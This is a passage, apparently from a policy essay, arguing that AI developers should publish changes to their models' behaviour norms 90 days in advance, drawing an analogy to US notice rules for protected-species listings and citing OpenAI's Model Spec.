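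The objection is stronger for people who rely on a norm, because each change costs them money or causes them distress, even if the developer later reverses it. Advance notice would help them more than rare reviews. American officials must publish a proposed change to the list of protected species at least 90 days before it takes effect. An AI developer could likewise publish a revised norm 90 days before its models follow it, except in emergencies. This would often add little delay, since OpenAI already writes its Model Spec for a point up to three months ahead. The counseling company would then have three months to adapt its service, and the family would have time to object.
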